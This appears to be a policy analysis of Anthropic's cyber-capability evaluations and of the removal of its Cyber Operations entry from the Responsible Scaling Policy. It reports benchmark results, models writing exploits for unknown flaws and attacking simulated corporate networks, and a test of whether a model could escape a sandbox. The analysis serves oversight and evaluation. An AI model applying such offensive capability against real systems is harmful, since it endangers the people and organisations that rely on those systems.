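Anthropic later compared three of these models in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Cybench*, a page in an online summary of that card, lists their average single-try scores on 35 challenges, each run thirty times. Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.6 scored 100%. On CyberGym, with one try per task, the same models scored 51%, 65% and 67%, respectively.

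Opus 4.6 had therefore *saturated* Cybench, meaning that it scored too high for the test to distinguish it from a stronger model. AI World, a website that covers AI, quotes Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 as calling the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". The same article reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% only at pass@30, whereas a later model did so on the first try. Anthropic's later comparison does not support this contrast, because it lists Opus 4.6 at 100% on single tries as well. Both reports of 100% can be true, because a pass@30 score is never lower than a pass@1 score on the same runs.

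Models saturated Cybench in about a year. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than half of the challenges with repeated tries. A year later, Opus 4.6 solved all of them on nearly every try. The two models were tested on slightly different subsets, but the difference is too small to explain the improvement, and the later measure was stricter.

New competitions are one alternative to fixed tests. Anthropic has entered Claude in contests ranging from high school events to expert-level ones with large prizes, including some in which teams defend a network against live attackers. Competitions provide new problems and human opponents, but they are harder to repeat for each new model.

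### The results together

| Model | Test | Tries per task | Result | Comparison with other rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | Anthropic's CTFs | Not published | Not published | None possible |
| | Cybench, 40 tasks, run by the US institute | 10 | 13 solved (32.5%) | Full set |
| | 47 tasks, run by the UK institute | 10 | 90% at non-expert level, 36% at apprentice level | Separate set |
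| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 36 CTF and range tasks | 5 to 30 | 13 of 23 easy, 4 of 13 medium | No hard tasks |
| | Cybench, 34 tasks | Solved at least once | 15 solved (44%) | Smaller set |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 58 CTF tasks | 30 | 23 of 29 easy, 5 of 15 medium, 3 of 14 hard | New mix of tasks, new time estimates |
| | Cybench, 39 tasks | 30 | 22 solved (56%) | Larger set |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 58 CTF tasks | 30 | 21 of 29 easy, 2 of 15 medium, 2 of 14 hard | Same as Opus 4 |
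| | Cybench, 39 tasks | 30 | 22 solved (56%) | Same as Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Cybench, 35 tasks | 30 | 18 solved (51%) | Opus 4 solved 16 on this set |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Cybench, 37 tasks | 30 | More than 80% | New subset |
| | 23 private CTF tasks | 1, averaged | Near zero at expert level | Different measure |
| | 9 cyber ranges | 5 | No success in 5 ranges | Incalmo removed, easier success rule |
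| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Cybench, 35 tasks | 1, averaged | 89% | Different measure |
| | CyberGym | 1 | 51% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Cybench, 35 tasks | 1, averaged | 100% | Saturated |
| | CyberGym | 1 | 67% | Not saturated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Cybench, 35 tasks | 1, averaged | 96% | Nearly saturated |
| | CyberGym | 1 | 65% | Not saturated |

The table supports the broad conclusion that Anthropic's models became much better at these tasks in sixteen months. Anthropic kept changing the tasks, the number of tries, or both, so a precise rate of progress can't be calculated from it. Most of the changes had good reasons, such as broken infrastructure or tests that had become too easy. But anyone deciding where to set a threshold would have wanted at least one set of tasks that stayed the same throughout.

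### Conclusions without a threshold

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card gives thresholds for its CBRN and AI research results. On one long virology task, a score below 50% would have helped to rule out dangerous ability, and a score above 80% would have pointed towards it. The model scored 69.7%, which was inconclusive. For software engineering, the threshold was 50% and the model scored 23%. The cyber section also has a paragraph headed "Threshold and evaluations", but that paragraph doesn't state a threshold.

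The scores could therefore support only two kinds of conclusion. Anthropic could say that one model did better than another on the same tasks with the same number of tries. It could also argue that a model lacked a dangerous ability because it failed at something easier. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not solve even the easy network challenges without special tools, so it very likely could not run an extensive intrusion against a well-defended company.

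The argument that a model is not dangerous because it fails some tests gets weaker as scores rise. Anthropic could still point to the 11 of 14 hard challenges that Opus 4 had not solved, and to the expert tasks and the five ranges for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6's perfect score on Cybench does not show that the model is dangerous, but it left Anthropic no failures on that benchmark to cite.

Anthropic could fairly reply that its judgement rested not only on scores but also on transcripts, expert opinion and the work of outside testers. Expert judgement may well be better than a crude pass mark, and Anthropic relied on judgement in its CBRN decisions too. But doubt about CBRN weapons led to ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, whereas in February 2025 doubt about whether the cyber risk was catastrophic required only further assessment.

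The statements that models were below ASL-4 thresholds in every domain are harder to defend. For cyber, Anthropic presumably meant the informal levels of ability it had described. But it had not said what score would reach those levels, so outsiders could not check whether models were below them.

### Do the tests measure "sophisticated destructive" attacks?

Solving a capture-the-flag challenge is weak evidence that a model meets the entry's definition, because the planted flaw is usually in a small program that no one is defending.

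The entry's first example was the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains. CyberGym comes closer to this than the other tests because it uses real software, in which models sometimes find unknown flaws. Sonnet 4.5 produced 197 crashes on CyberGym, then narrowed them, in about three hours of automated work, to six high-quality candidates for further investigation. This is useful evidence about discovery, but it doesn't show that the model could turn a crash into a working exploit or combine exploits into a chain.

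None of Anthropic's listed challenge categories covered writing complex malware, the second example in the definition. The British institute counted malicious code among the skills relevant to cyber risk but did not assess it in its 2024 tests. This part of the definition therefore went largely unmeasured, at least in the published results.

The cyber ranges are a good match for the third example, extensive network intrusion, because the model has to get into a network and move between machines. But the entry specified intrusions that are hard to detect. The published measures for Sonnet 4.5 were how many assets the model obtained and how reliably, so a model could score well even if its intrusion was easy to detect.

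The tests also ended in theft rather than destruction. The skills needed for each largely overlap, and testers have little reason to make a model wreck a simulated network it already controls. However, disabling a power plant or a hospital also takes knowledge of specialised equipment. The British institute treated knowledge of critical infrastructure as a separate skill and did not test it either.

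Another limitation of the automated tests could make a model look safer than it was. The entry covered models that "enhance" attacks as well as those that automate them, but in these tests the model worked alone. If it completed nine-tenths of a challenge and then got stuck, it scored zero, though a skilled attacker might have finished the rest in minutes. For biological weapons, Anthropic had directly measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people by giving them a planning task with and without the model. Anthropic's own employees averaged 57% with the model and 27% without it. Anthropic reported no comparable trial for cyber attacks in the cards up to September 2025.

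## What happened to the entry when the policy was rewritten in 2026?

Anthropic deleted the Cyber Operations entry when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In 2024 it had hoped to set a cyber threshold in a later version, but the new policy doesn't cover cyber at all, and Anthropic gave no reason for leaving it out. A second document, which Anthropic had published two months earlier to comply with new laws, does cover cyber attacks and includes tiers for assessing how dangerous a model's abilities are.

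### Four thresholds, none for cyber

In place of version 2.0's two tables, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a single table with four thresholds:

- *Non-novel chemical or biological weapons*: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons.
- *Novel chemical or biological weapons*: the model can significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.
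- *High-stakes sabotage opportunities*: people rely on the AI system so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- *Automated research in key domains*: the model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields that affect international security.

Version 3.0 has no list of capabilities to investigate and does not mention cyber operations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has the same four thresholds. By version 3.4, the latest, Anthropic had renamed the sabotage threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but had not added one for cyber. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 cover automated research, novel weapons, Risk Reports and outside review, but not cyber.

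Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds, which now cover only chemical and biological weapons. It therefore seems to have narrowed the policy generally rather than singling out cyber.

The deletion also ended the modest duties that came with the entry:

| Under the 2024 entry | In version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Test models for cyber ability | No such duty |
| Consult cyber experts | No such duty, though Anthropic will "usually" seek outside experts' views on its Risk Reports |
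| Record notable cyber results | No such duty, though Risk Reports must give evidence on the threats they cover |
| Consider tiered access or phased deployment | No such duty for cyber |
| Aim to set a cyber threshold | No such aim |
| Hope to publish updates about every six months | Risk Reports every three to six months, which need not cover cyber |

### General wording that could cover cyber

Some of the new policy's general wording is broad enough to include cyber attacks. Once a model can help with non-novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause "catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. On a literal reading, this includes a catastrophic cyber attack, and Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation. The matching recommendation for novel weapons covers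 only the sort of harm described in its row. The broader wording may just be loose drafting, since the row on non-novel weapons is otherwise about chemical and biological weapons.

The recommendation for automated research is broader and calls for a strong argument that no user, including one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This would cover the attackers best able to use a supply of zero-days, whom the ASL-3 security standard had left out. The recommendation may already apply, because Anthropic stated in the November 2026 filing quoted by Zinner that it had met the current research threshold.

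But this is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Its own plans for models at this level are security research, monitoring of its AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming and reviewed Risk Reports. Some of this would help against hackers, but none of it is specific to cyber misuse. A model could also become very good at hacking before it could automate research.

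Hacking skill is also relevant to the sabotage threshold, because a model that can break into its developer's systems has more ways to sabotage them. But that threshold mainly concerns what an AI system might do within a company or government that relies on it, rather than a criminal using a model to attack a hospital.

### Possible reasons for the deletion

Anthropic's announcement of the new policy, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gave three reasons for the rewrite. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company alone could not easily meet the demands of the higher safety levels. None of these reasons is about cyber misuse. The word "cyber" appears in the announcement only in a passage about protecting model weights from "the most cyber-capable institutions".

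Anthropic gave biology as its example of an unclear threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Cyber has part of this problem, because a model can solve every challenge in a public test set without being able to cause a catastrophe. But better evidence should be easier to get. Testers can check in hours whether an exploit works, and they can rerun an attack on a simulated network with each new model. They would not have to wait for laboratory work, though they would still have to judge how much real damage an attacker could do.

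Anthropic kept other thresholds despite difficulties. It rewrote the one for automated research in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4, where it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic also made the novel weapons threshold much more specific in version 3.3. The threshold now applies to a model that can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The policy describes the team using the model (millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes), the baseline (the best AI models of 2023) and the scale of harm (comparable to COVID-19 or worse). The 2024 cyber entry included none of these details. Anthropic could have tried a similar threshold for cyber, perhaps one for a model that can replace the few people able to build exploit chains against well-defended systems.

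Another possibility is that Anthropic did not consider cyber attacks catastrophic enough. The new policy gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic harm. This is a higher threshold than the 2023 figure of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and few cyber attacks would meet it.

However, Anthropic does count cyber as a catastrophic risk when it proposes laws. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber as one of four such risks that regulation should address, and says frontier models can now find critical software flaws. Under the proposed rules, developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. So Anthropic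 wants the law to require more on cyber than its own voluntary policy does.

The introduction to version 3.0 comes closest to explaining the deletion. Anthropic wanted to keep the policy focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and to cover any further legal requirements in separate documents. This would explain the deletion if Anthropic considered cyber a lower priority or thought its legal documents covered it well enough. But legal coverage alone cannot be the reason, because chemical and biological weapons appear in both the policy and the legal framework.

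### Company plans and industry recommendations

The table in version 3.0 has three columns: the capability, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic separated its own plans from its industry recommendations because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

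Since cyber has no row, Anthropic has neither a plan for it nor a recommendation to other developers. The missing recommendation is more surprising than the missing plan, because Anthropic could have recommended a standard for cyber without promising to meet it if other developers did not. The uncertainty that held the company back in 2024 also matters less in the new format, because Anthropic can recommend that developers make a strong argument that a risk is under control, without specifying exact tests or listing safeguards in advance.

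A cyber row would also have bound Anthropic less than a threshold did in version 2.0. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though it did not lower any existing protections. In a critical blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, and complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what a good argument is. If this criticism is right, leaving cyber out mattered less than it would have under the old rules.

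Anthropic kept some conditional commitments to delay development. For example, if it has a clear lead with a model that meets the automated research threshold, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Cyber ability alone cannot trigger this delay.

A separate commitment could apply sooner. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard against one of Anthropic's "prioritized risks", and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so. If a rival built better defences against AI-assisted hacking, Anthropic would have to decide whether cyber was one of those risks. Cyber's absence from the table suggests that it is not.

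### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken them just because it has fallen short.

The examples Anthropic gave in February included ambitious research on information security and a method of red-teaming its own safeguards that finds more than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do. The security research would make a model with strong hacking skills harder to steal, and the red-teaming could expose weaknesses in safeguards against cyber misuse. But Anthropic presented neither goal as a response to cyber misuse. In April, it said it had launched the security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could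 improve its safeguards. Longer retention might, for example, help staff spot an attack spread over many sessions.

Risk Reports are more relevant to cyber. They cover all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Unlike a system card, which mostly presents a single model at release, a Risk Report is meant to combine capabilities, threats and protections into an overall judgement. In a Risk Report on cyber, Anthropic could explain how test scores relate to danger, which the earlier system cards left open.

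Anthropic does not have to include cyber, however. The reports must cover the threats in the table, and the company chooses any others. It must publish its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess, so readers should at least be able to learn why it included or excluded cyber.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 with version 3.0, and its second on 14 August. The second covers the period from the first report to 15 July. Anthropic's notice of the August report said that the reports deal particularly with the catastrophic risks in the policy. It did not list those risks, so it is not evidence that cyber received a full risk assessment.

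Cyber counts for even less in the rules on internal models. Under version 3.4, a Risk Report has to cover an internal model only if the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. If Anthropic kept a model in-house because it was dangerously good at finding software flaws, the report would not have to cover it unless it also met that test. Such a model would probably also be better at programming and research, so the report might well have to cover it for that reason.

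Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. In version 3.0, the comparison was with the models in the latest Risk Report. By version 3.4, it was with models that Anthropic had publicly analysed for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment or automated research, another list that does not include cyber.

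Another possible check is external review, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request for all or part of a Risk Report since version 3.2. If a report has a section on cyber, the Trust could send that section to specialists.

### The framework for California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and was the first major AI company to set out such plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

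The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the framework has a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities against these risk categories" and explains its approach to mitigations. So Anthropic had cyber tiers in its legal framework while its voluntary policy still listed cyber as something to investigate. The announcement did not describe the level of hacking ability that defines each tier or the safeguards that go with it.

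Anthropic revised the compliance framework's tiers on 2 March 2026, six days after version 3.0 of the RSP took effect. The timing suggests that the rewrite prompted the revision. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in AI developers' safety frameworks, reproduces the framework's changelog, which records the revision as "across all four systemic risk categories". These must include cyber. The changelog's entries for June and July list changes to the thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, but none to the cyber tiers.

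*Silent Revision* found that the portal hosting the framework, which now covers cyber operations, no longer carried the three earlier versions. A reader who relied on the portal therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had made the cyber tiers stricter or looser in March. The RSP's history is easier to check, because Anthropic keeps every version on its website, with marked-up comparisons for several.

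The compliance framework has more legal force, at least. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine is small for a company that has raised $65 billion in a single funding round, but a public finding that Anthropic had broken the law might hurt it more.

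Anthropic had planned for its voluntary policy to describe what it considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law. For cyber, the law instead went further than the policy. Anthropic also praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". But the law does not stop Anthropic from quietly abandoning commitments that exist only in the RSP, such as the promise to test for cyber ability before or after deployment.

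### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic as a signatory as of December 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk, and Anthropic uses the compliance framework, among other documents, to address the code's requirements.

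The code always treats four risks as systemic, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025): CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore cannot leave cyber out. These four are probably the "four systemic risk categories" in Anthropic's changelog. If so, the compliance framework's structure comes at least partly from the EU, and Anthropic could not delete the framework's cyber tiers as easily as it deleted the RSP entry.

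METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might do this by making attacks much easier for newcomers or greatly increasing the damage attackers can do. This definition is clearer than Anthropic's 2024 entry, which did not specify whether the concern was amateurs or experts. METR's definition also does not require an attack to be destructive, so large-scale espionage could count.

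In METR's example, developers define at least one tier for each risk beyond what their models can already do, describe the safeguards that tier needs, and estimate when they might reach it. Such a cyber tier would be very close to the threshold that Anthropic had put off in the RSP.

METR included a sample cyber tier. A model reaches this tier if it could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than the cost of hiring human experts. To meet the test, it must be able to solve offensive challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, and do so half the time. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that could stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of customers who wanted its advanced hacking abilities.

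METR did not claim its example was the state of the art, and warned that the safeguards might not be sufficient. Its test also has the usual weakness of challenge scores. Still, the example shows that someone could write a numerical cyber threshold with matching safeguards in 2025, before Anthropic deleted its entry.

### Dropped, moved or absorbed?

The general wording about catastrophic harm doesn't name any cyber capability or require any cyber test, and it mostly takes effect only when a model crosses a threshold for something else. It is too weak to support the view that Anthropic absorbed cyber into the rest of the policy.

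There is a better case that cyber operations moved to the compliance framework, which has tiers for cyber offence and carries legal penalties. The 2024 entry had neither. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* reported that every member firm had published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. For Anthropic, a member, this remained true after the rewrite only because of the compliance framework.

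But Anthropic never announced a move. The two documents overlapped for about two months, and Anthropic then removed cyber from the RSP without referring readers to the other document. Some of the old commitments, such as the aim of setting a threshold in the RSP itself, lapsed. More accurately, Anthropic dropped cyber from its voluntary policy and kept it in a document it had to write anyway.

This makes Anthropic's cyber commitments more dependent on outside law. If Congress overrode California's act, the company would no longer face state fines for breaking its framework, though its commitments under the EU code would remain. Anthropic has argued that Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passes a rigorous federal law at least as strong as the one the company proposes.

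## How have cyber results been reported since the rewrite?

Anthropic kept testing its models for hacking ability after it deleted the Cyber Operations entry in February 2026. It now reports the results in a cyber chapter of the system card, separate from the chapter on the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first card under the new policy reports that Claude Mythos Preview finds unknown flaws in major software and often turns them into working exploits. Anthropic does not appear to have said that any model meets its 2024 definition, but its evidence suggests that Mythos Preview does.

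### Mythos Preview and the policy

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended Anthropic's duty to test for cyber ability. On the same day, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview, its strongest model at hacking up to that point. There is no evidence that one event prompted the other, and Anthropic must have drafted the policy earlier.

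The system card, published on 7 April, was Anthropic's first for a model that it was not putting on general sale. Anthropic gave the model's cyber skills as the main reason for holding it back, but stated in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

In the card's chapter on the policy, Anthropic assessed the four threats the policy covers, which do not include cyber attacks, and concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low". Anthropic's reason for keeping the model off the market does not appear in that chapter.

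The two positions are compatible, because the policy uses "catastrophic" only for harms on a global scale. The Frontier Compliance Framework has a much lower threshold, and its examples are more than 50 deaths in a single incident and $1 billion in financial damage. A large cyber attack could plausibly cost $1 billion, so it could count as catastrophic under the framework but not under the policy.

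### Tests on real software

Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, on each of ten tries. Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%, so the result doesn't measure the difference between the two models. Anthropic had also found grading errors that marked correct answers as wrong, so its scores for older models may not match those in earlier cards. Anthropic had stopped running Cybench by the time of Claude Opus 4.8.

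Models still scored differently on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real programs. With one try at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. But this test was also close to its limit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimates that about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely to identify it, which would limit scores to about 95%, and suspects that the real limit is lower. Epoch AI also used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7. The revision removes nearly half of the original 16-point gap between the two models.

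Anthropic therefore gave more weight to a new test of exploit development. The test used crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of Firefox, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and asked each model to turn them into an exploit that could copy a secret file. Each model got five attempts starting from each category, or 250 in all. Full success earned one point and partial control half a point.

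*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, reported 181 working exploits and 29 cases of partial control. If those figures come from the same 250 attempts, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 72% of the time. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, whichever crash the attempt started from. Anthropic removed those two bugs and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still did best. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. Sonnet 4.6 did better once the two best bugs were gone. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had recognised those bugs as promising and then wasted its attempts on them.

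The test also left out the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences, so a success is only one step in an exploit chain.

Anthropic also tested whether models could find flaws themselves. It ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash the model caused on a scale from step one (a basic crash) to step five (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached step three once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached step five on ten separate, fully patched programs. Even a success rate of ten in 7,000 would be useful to an attacker who can run the whole search.

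### The search for unknown flaws

Known flaws are imperfect test material because a model may have read about them in training. Zero-days avoid this problem, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic's researchers therefore spent several weeks before the release having Mythos Preview look for zero-days in real software.

Carlini and colleagues reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old. It once combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

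Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skills came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer can't predict from its training plans when a model will become good at hacking, which supports the routine testing that the 2024 entry had required.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest so that attackers could not use them. It published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of some findings so that readers can later confirm it had them at the time. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and came within one level in 98%. The contractors were not independent of Anthropic, but such close agreement would be very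 unlikely if the model had mostly invented flaws.

Some findings were less alarming than the headlines. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that isolates virtual machines from the computer they run on, but it could not produce a working exploit.

Mozilla provided some outside confirmation. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, the model identified 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, while an earlier scan with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes. The comparison is suggestive, but the scans covered different Firefox versions and may have involved very different amounts of effort.

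All the evidence about finding flaws is hard to interpret, mainly because the results depend on how much effort goes into searching as well as on the model's ability. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview, so some of the rise may reflect more searching rather than an improved ability to find flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers reportedly already used several AI scanners, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

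The evidence on exploits is stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in exploiting them, judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms. This distinction matters because the 2024 definition names exploit chains and does not mention finding single flaws.

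### The British institute's simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet under an earlier name, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, covers capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges.

On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In a later AISI chart, its success rate was 68.6% and Opus 4.7's was 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

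The ranges test whether a model can combine such skills. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10 attempts, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

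Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure was not clear evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With ten attempts per checkpoint, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The results on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, are better evidence of a real improvement.

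According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners this stronger version on 7 April. If that is right, the first British results understated the capabilities of a model that companies were already using. Anthropic's card has the same problem, since the outside cyber tests it describes also used an early snapshot. A regulator who relied on the first published figures would have had information about a month out of date.

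AISI made the attack much easier than a real one in several ways:

- it directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the model did not have to break in from outside;
- the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders;
- they lacked defensive tools that real networks often have;
- the model lost nothing for actions that would have set off security alerts.

AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. A success rate of 3 in 10 is also less useful to an attacker on a real network, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders.

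AISI was running out of tests that were hard enough. It estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt, under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI could no longer tell at what task length the model's reliability would begin to fall. It is building cyber ranges with active defences.

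Anthropic reported similar findings from outside testers in its card. It also reported that Mythos Preview failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

### Mythos 5 and the two tiers

In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, went to vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, is for general use. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for cyber ability and reported no separate scores for Fable 5, whose safeguards pass cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

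In this card, Anthropic placed Mythos 5, the strongest model it had ever tested for cyber, in cyber Tier 1 of its compliance framework. A Tier 1 model gives "meaningful technical assistance" with attacks that use known techniques, but still needs people to complete large-scale operations. A Tier 2 model conducts operations "completely and autonomously", develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its foothold.

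That placement is open to question, because a weaker model had already completed a 32-step attack by itself and written exploits for unknown flaws. In Anthropic's favor, AISI's network was small and undefended, and nobody had shown that a model could hold on to a network while defenders tried to remove it. Epoch AI also reports Mozilla's finding that Mythos Preview did not turn up entirely new classes of flaw, so its work could be described as applying known methods to new targets. The placement depends largely on what counts as "novel offensive capability development", and Anthropic attached no score to either tier when it set them out. It does associate a range of test scores with Tier 2 for harmful manipulation, another risk in the framework.

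The main new test was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and can earn up to 16 "flags" for progress, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. Unlike the Firefox test, ExploitBench leaves some of the software's built-in defences on. Software checks every step and varies the conditions so that a model can't pass by hard-coding an answer.

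Mythos 5 earned 10.44 flags on average and used more than half of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. The average rose to 10.75 when Anthropic added an automatic prompt to keep going if the model stopped early. The table below also gives results from CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular in which a model must complete an attack from start to finish. Epoch AI took those scores from Anthropic's launch post.

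| Model | ExploitBench: tries per flaw | Average flags out of 16 | Share of flags, three tries per flaw | CyScenarioBench: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 5 | 10.75 | 78% | 36.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 9.90 | 69% | 29.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 5.56 | 40% | 16.6% |

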